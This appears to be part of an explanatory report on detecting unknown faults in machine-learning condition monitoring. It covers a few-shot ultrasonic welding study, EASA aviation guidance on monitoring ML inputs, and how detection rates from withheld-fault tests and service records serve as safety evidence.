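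An engineer therefore has to examine the groups and decide what each one is. Some will be known classes under changed conditions, and their samples belong in the existing classes. If a group is a new fault, all parts of the hybrid model need updating. Retraining only the class model would leave the known-class density low for the new fault, and the monitor would keep reporting it as unknown. The prior for the unknown state should also fall, since one of its faults now has its own class.

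### Learning a damaged welding tool from five examples

In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring*, Eslaminia, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this whole sequence on ultrasonic metal welding, which joins metals without melting them and is common in electric car battery packs. They had 270 welds, with sensor data such as power and sound. The welding tool was new, worn or damaged, and the metal surface was clean, contaminated or polished, which gave nine classes of 30 welds each. They trained a network on the six classes with a new or worn tool and withheld all welds made with the damaged one.

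The detector uses 100 features from the network's second hidden layer. For each known class, it finds the main directions in which these features vary and sets limits at three standard deviations in each direction. It flags a weld as unknown if the weld falls outside the limits of every class. If the weld fits exactly one class, it gets that label, and if it fits several, the detector uses the network's softmax output to choose the label.

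This method uses neither a prior nor a density for unseen classes. Its false alarm rate depends on how many directions it keeps. If the features are independent and Gaussian, a weld from a known class falls outside that class's limits 0.3% of the time with one direction and 2.7% of the time with ten, though it may still fall within another class's limits.

The detector flagged every weld made with the damaged tool and labelled 94% of the known welds correctly, for an overall accuracy of 96%. However, the withheld classes all involved the same kind of tool damage, so the test gives little evidence of whether the detector would flag other faults, such as a loose part or a failing sensor.

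Eslaminia and colleagues then grouped the unknown welds to save labelling work. They described each weld by its average similarity to each of the six known classes and applied a clustering algorithm with a preset limit on cluster size. The algorithm produced five clusters with a purity of 72%, meaning that 72% of the welds belonged to the most common class in their cluster. If an engineer picked five welds from a cluster of that purity, the chance that all five belonged to its main class would be about 19%. An engineer can easily check five welds one by one, but labelling a whole cluster after a glance at a few of its welds is risky.

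Eslaminia and colleagues added one new class to the network using only five labelled welds. They gave the network an extra output, froze its first two hidden layers and retrained the rest. The updated network classified 98% of the test welds correctly, and in every error it mistook one old class for another. When they added three classes at once with very few examples of each, accuracy fell, mainly because the network confused the new classes with each other.

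The network retained the old classes, but this was an easy test because the update data still included about 25 welds from each old class, so the network could relearn them. Without the old recordings, a network might forget known faults while learning a new one, and this experiment does not measure that risk. A team can avoid the problem by storing its training data, at least while the data set is this small.

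### What aviation guidance asks of a monitor

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA expects developers to define the operating conditions a machine-learning component is designed for and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. When the inputs fall outside those conditions, the surrounding system has to keep the operation safe.

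The guidance treats this monitoring as fairly simple for a few tabular inputs and much harder for images, where it suggests an out-of-distribution detector. Even with only a few inputs, checking each input's range separately would miss faults like the earlier mismatch between the readings of two sensors on one shaft.

EASA also says that operators' training and instructions should include procedures for the monitor's possible outputs, and that warnings of unsafe conditions should arrive early enough for operators to act. Developers should decide in advance which data to record in service, and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold. For now, EASA does not accept machine learning in items at the highest assurance levels, where failures have the most serious consequences.

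These are objectives, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that the agency does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them. Binding rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, with a second proposal planned for 2026. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* finds that the existing small-aeroplane specifications it considered do not adequately cover machine learning.

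### Using a detection rate as safety evidence

When a safety assessment must be quantitative, EASA expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often a component will fail. It acknowledges that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult. One way a novelty detector can fail is by missing an unseen fault. The frequency of this failure is the rate at which unseen faults occur multiplied by the fraction that the detector misses.

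The machine in the maintenance example has an unseen fault about once in 4,900 hours. Suppose its monitor has detected all seven types of fault that engineers withheld in tests. The 95% lower bound on its detection rate, calculated earlier, is 65%, so it could miss a fault as often as once in 13,900 hours. If the engineers chose the seven types because they were easy to stage, that bound no longer holds. The conservative assumption is then that the monitor misses every unseen fault, or about one every 4,900 hours.

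To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 99% of fault types, a team would have to test 299 randomly chosen types and detect them all. More windows from the same faults would not help, because they add no new types. Few machines have 299 types of fault that a team can stage safely.

Tests on withheld faults are still useful for finding important faults that a monitor misses, comparing two designs at the same false alarm rate, and checking whether a software update has made detection worse.

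Service records are better evidence about future faults because nobody chooses which faults occur. Each time maintenance staff find a new kind of fault, they can check whether the monitor flagged it. One machine would take almost four years to produce seven such faults, but a fleet of 100 would take about two weeks and could reach 299 in 20 months. The detection rate estimated from these records will still be somewhat too high, because faults that both the monitor and the staff miss are never logged.
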